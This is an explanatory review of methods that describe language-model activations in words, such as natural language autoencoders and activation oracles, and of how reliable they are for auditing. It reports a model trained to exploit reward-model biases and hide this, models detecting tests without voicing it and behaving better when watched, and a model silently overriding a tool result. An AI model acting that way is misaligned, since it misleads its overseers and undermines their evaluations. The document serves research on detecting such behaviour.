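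### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

The first methods needed no training. As Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Patchscopes and a similar method, SelfIE, copy the activation at the last token of a text into a second run of the model. There, the model uses the copied activation to complete an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is". Both methods rely on the model's ability to interpret its own activations outside their usual place.

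LatentQA trains a second model to answer questions about activations. Its data set pairs questions with activations from conversations, and researchers can answer each question from an instruction in the conversation. In one example, a user asks for a paradox about quantum mechanics, and the second model has to say how the assistant engages the user.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept this approach and added other kinds of training data, including classification tasks. An activation oracle is a model trained in this way to answer any question about an activation. In their leading example, they fine-tuned a model to play Taboo by hinting at a secret word ("tree") without saying it. The oracle revealed both the word and the model's goal.

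Other groups have trained models to explain features, for instance by predicting an SAE feature's label. A model trained on labels from top-activating examples learns to write input labels more efficiently, but would probably also leave out whatever those labels leave out.

Supervised methods need example activations whose contents someone already knows. Researchers usually don't have such examples for a plan or doubt that the model never writes down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need them.

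### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The activation reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. Training minimises the average reconstruction loss

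$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

so a description is good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Each training step works as follows.

1. Take the activation at one token, in a middle or late layer, and scale it to length 1.
2. Insert it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word's embedding, and have the verbalizer write a description of four or five short passages.
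3. Give the description to the reconstructor and measure how far its vector is from the original.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with a small error.
5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its vector for this description moves closer to the original.

Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense when they received an activation instead of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a supervised warm start, training both halves of the NLA on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. The fraction of variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, raising this fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

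For two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the squared error is $2 - 2\cos\theta$. If the average activation has length 0.5, always predicting it gives an error of $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. A fraction of 0.35 then corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.76 between the original and rebuilt activations, and a fraction of 0.75 corresponds to about 0.91.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code that people can't read. Training discourages this by penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from its warm-start behaviour. The researchers also paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French before reconstruction. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor mostly uses the ordinary meaning of the words.

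An NLA description is about one activation on one text, whereas an input label has to fit every text on which a feature is active. The description can therefore mention "rabbit" at a line break without covering every other use of the rabbit feature.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot. Earlier circuit tracing had found a planned rhyme in a smaller Claude model at the end of the first line. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the same point repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt.

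To test whether the rabbit mattered, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's real activation $h$ at the line break:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With a large enough strength $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers had trained the NLA at the layer known to hold the plan.

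This is better evidence for the reconstructor than for the verbalizer. The reconstructor turned a change of words into a direction that the model uses. But a direction from "rabbit" to "mouse" might steer the rhyme even if the verbalizer had only guessed "rabbit". The edited text also contained the new rhyme, so the direction may just have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids the latter problem. A system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description at one token of the code, then steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not specify odd or even numbers. The behaviour was fragile and did not recur with the public version of the model.

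### A calculation and a suspicion that the model left out

In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem and influenced the answer more than the tool's output did.

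Here the NLA suggested an intermediate result that the model hadn't written down, and the role it played. But the verbalizer began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could have recovered the sum from the activation and worked out 491 itself. The graph was needed to show that the model under study had worked out 491.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. From each transcript, they took 50 random tokens of the model's response, generated a description at each, and marked the transcript as aware if any description indicated that the model thought it was in a test. They marked more than 5% of transcripts as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. They also marked 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) as aware.

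Each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged, so if one description in 1,000 were wrong, about 5% of transcripts would be marked as aware by mistake. Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected the subject of the text rather than suspicion by the model. In the blackmail test, the measure also missed suspicion that the model had written down, because few of the sampled tokens were near that passage.

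Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tried. This is expected if the measure tracks the model's suspicion, but also if it only reflects how suspicious the prompts look. Steering is a stronger test because it changes the activations directly. On all six evaluations tested, adding a direction for being tested raised the measure and subtracting the direction lowered it, including where the model wrote nothing about tests. This shows that the NLA can detect such a direction when it is present. It is harder to establish whether the direction was equally strong without steering, and the researchers treat their figures as relative, not as the model's actual degree of belief.

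### An audit without the training data

The most practical test used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included invented documents about a University of Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model had learned that its odd behaviors exploited errors in its reward model.

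Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not done reliably. In a typical success, the agent prompted the model to show a quirk, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA described the quirk as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual quirks but none for the idea that connected them.

The NLA also improved agents' success when they could search the full training data, but not when they could search only the pretraining documents. In those documents, a search for "reward model" found the Oxford study almost immediately. The NLA did not help agents find significantly more quirks. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model named specific biases but not the general idea.

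The verbalizer started as a copy of the compromised model, so its weights held knowledge of the Oxford study. Some of the descriptions could have come from that knowledge rather than from the activations. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish between these sources. The source may not matter to an auditor who only wants to expose the objective, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the NLA reads thoughts.

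### How much of the input remains

All of these methods learn from text that surrounds the activation, though none compares a description with a set of matching passages. The warm start for NLAs uses summaries of the preceding text. Opus 4.5 writes them from that text alone, when prompted to say what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. About 95% of the text used to train the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from conversations with earlier models. The NLAs were therefore trained on few or no reasoning traces from the models they describe.

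Activation oracles are tied to the text even more directly. Their standard training includes LatentQA, classification, and predicting the tokens before or after a stretch of activations, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained oracles to reproduce up to 50 preceding tokens. After two or three million such examples, some oracles ignored a question about hints and tried to reproduce the preceding text instead.

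Reinforcement learning creates an incentive for an NLA to do more than summarize the text, because the reward depends on the activation. But repeating the text would often help with reconstruction too, since the activation is a function of the text, and the descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. They are limited to about 500 tokens, so they can't copy a long context in full. Describing some of the model's processing may also be more efficient than quoting everything that led to it.

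*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the more basic objection that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and a false account of what the activation does could pass that test. For instance, if the model always computes 408 on texts that mention tiles, "a passage about tiles" might be enough to rebuild the activation even though it omits the result. The objection has some support from research on initialisation, in which NLAs with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy but produced explanations that differed in plausibility.

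### Confabulation, and what counts as unsupported

NLA descriptions contain many false details, called confabulations. One description, for a text about Korean history, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. Removing a true claim also damaged reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

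They found that confabulation was substantial but stayed at about the same rate during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They also tested the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic had released. In the table, a reader model uses only the description to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options, and a second model checks each claim against the text.

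| Model under study | Correct continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of description in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The descriptions are thus very informative but mostly unsupported. Some of the errors are inventions. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description listed several other names as the singer's real name, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

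However, a claim counts as "unsupported" if the text up to that token does not support it. At the line break in the couplet, the text does not mention a rabbit, so a correct report that the model plans to write "rabbit" would count as confabulation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether the context supports a description, not whether the description is right about the model's computation. The check is another form of input matching, and it works worst for the states NLAs are meant to reveal, which do not appear in the text.

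The same problem affects one proposed remedy. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training that rewarded claims a judge could verify and penalised claims it could refute. Claims about the text became much more accurate. Only one ability clearly declined, which was reporting a concept the researchers had injected into the activation. A reader can't find such a concept in the text. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

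Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction reward instead. With activations and predictions of length 1, the lowest expected loss after a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that the description fits. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of these directions, but left and right cancel out, so $\mu(z) = 0$ and the loss remains 2. The description is true and informative but earns nothing. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" now settles the matter. On three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in confabulation.

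### Privileged information

Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested whether the tasks used to evaluate earlier methods required such information. One task was to name a country's currency from the activations on the country's name. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question, but no activations.

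| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Model trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Same model, given only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average. Next, they trained a model to recover the original text from the activations and answered the questions from the recovered text. This approach matched the LatentQA model on most tasks when it used the activations from all tokens. A method that never receives the text may therefore still work by recovering the text and answering from it.

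In a final set of experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people, then had a LatentQA model without this knowledge read its activations. The LatentQA model named a person's country correctly 72% of the time when the countries fitted the names, such as Italy for an Italian name. Accuracy fell to 3% after the researchers shuffled the countries and was zero with made-up names and attributes, which shows that the LatentQA model had been guessing from the names.

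They also reversed the setup, so that the verbalizer had learned about the made-up people and the model that produced the activations had not. The LatentQA verbalizer still gave the "correct" attributes 12% to 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing could explain the lower figures but is unlikely to explain the higher ones.

These experiments used models with about 8 billion weights and methods older than NLAs. They show that a verbalizer can do well without privileged information from activations and can supply knowledge of its own, but they don't show that activations lack such information.

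### One text and two models

For a description to add something to the text, it should help a reader who already has the text. Let $s$ be the text, $z$ the description and $R$ a reader at least as capable as the model under study. If $y$ is a fact about the model, such as which answer it will give, then the gain is

$$G = \mathrm{Acc}_R(s, z) - \mathrm{Acc}_R(s)$$

A positive $G$ is necessary but not enough, because the verbalizer may have done reasoning that the reader did not. The gain should also disappear when the description comes from a different model's activation on the same text.

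Li and colleagues suggest controlling for this by choosing inputs on which two models respond differently and checking whether the description changes with the model. In the tile example, suppose one model is about to write 408 after "17 × 24 =" and another is about to write 398.

| How the verbalizer produces its description | Model about to write 408 | Model about to write 398 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the model's result | 408 | 398 |
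| Recovers the sum and does it correctly | 408 | 408 |
| Recovers only the topic | a product | a product |

The text is identical in both columns, so reading it can't distinguish the models. Only the first verbalizer's output contains information about the particular model. To be useful for studying reasoning, that verbalizer would also have to pass this test when the difference comes from ordinary training and concerns an intermediate step. Researchers would then have to confirm that step by intervention.

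### What the 2026 evidence adds

Taboo models come close to this design, because fine-tuning puts the secret word in the weights and the prompt doesn't contain it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the Taboo model and gave the difference to an NLA. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions mentioned the word most often at the start of the assistant's turn, before the model had given any hints from which a reader might guess it.

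This is good evidence that verbalizers can convey information that is not in the text, but the case is favourable because researchers trained each model to keep one word in mind. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) argues that, at least under its definition, such fine-tuned secrets are the only content for which a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript. An unwritten 408 would not qualify, because a sufficiently capable reader of the transcript could compute it.

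The reader's capability makes a large practical difference. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. The activations evidently held information that the model couldn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen with the descriptions. An auditor who can give the text to a stronger model might therefore gain nothing from the NLA, but this isn't possible when the audited model is the strongest available.

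Results on the causes of behaviour are weaker. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. When Qwen answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA description whether the mark had influenced the model. The judge's performance did not improve after the first 100 of 500 rounds of NLA training, or when the NLA was given more layers and earlier positions. Bazzani and Mossing also cite another 2026 study, in which NLAs and several other methods predicted whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour no better than the transcript alone.

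More training made some descriptions less useful. In one test, Qwen had to answer competition maths problems immediately, and a judge checked whether the description mentioned a plausible solution method. The score rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Information about the method may help less in rebuilding the activation than information about the wording. The test is lenient, because a method can be plausible without being the one the model used.

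### Long reasoning traces

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At 500 tokens per description, a 13,000-token reasoning trace would produce 6.5 million tokens to read.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions needed by averaging activations over windows of up to 256 tokens. A window of 64 tokens would cut the same trace to about 200 descriptions. Whether averaging loses information depends on how long a state lasts. The Taboo word became harder to recover as the window widened, because it was concentrated at one point. In another test, Qwen invented facts after a tool failed, and the descriptions sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". This sign of awareness became easier to detect as the window widened, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. Wider windows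 might therefore make a lasting doubt easier to detect but miss a brief recognition that 398 is wrong.

### Replacement, hypotheses and practical tasks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the best case for replacing feature labels with descriptions. A description can express a relation between ideas, while an SAE is limited to a fixed dictionary, and the audit of Haiku 3.5 depended on such a relation. They expect that models which translate between activations and language could become the main way researchers work with model internals. For now they call NLAs a complement to other tools, partly because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given claim. Some information may also be hard to put into words. The character count that determines a line break could be an example, since no number words for it appeared in the J-lens results.

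A more modest approach is to treat descriptions as hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the mention of vodka, and well before the model wrote any Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. The false details in the descriptions mattered little because the conclusion was based on the experiment and the training data.

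This view also explains why an open-ended description can be more useful than an answer to a question. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian can answer yes because the question suggests it, while an NLA has no such cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points in either direction.

The largest laboratories have moved towards judging methods by results on practical problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring progress on tasks with a checkable outcome, such as uncovering a hidden goal, and for first trying simple methods like prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought. They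 regret spending much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction scores, from which they learned little about what SAEs were good for. In their experience, SAEs help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, but a purpose-built data set works better once researchers know what they want to study.

The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. Subtracting a direction for that recognition raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

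Anthropic's team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team's main long-term aim had been to decompose models into interpretable parts and explain how those parts interact. The team now prioritises work likely to affect safety within 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that models don't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

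Judged by practical usefulness, sentences are not necessarily better than input labels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, selects individual neurons using top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. These neurons mostly detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.
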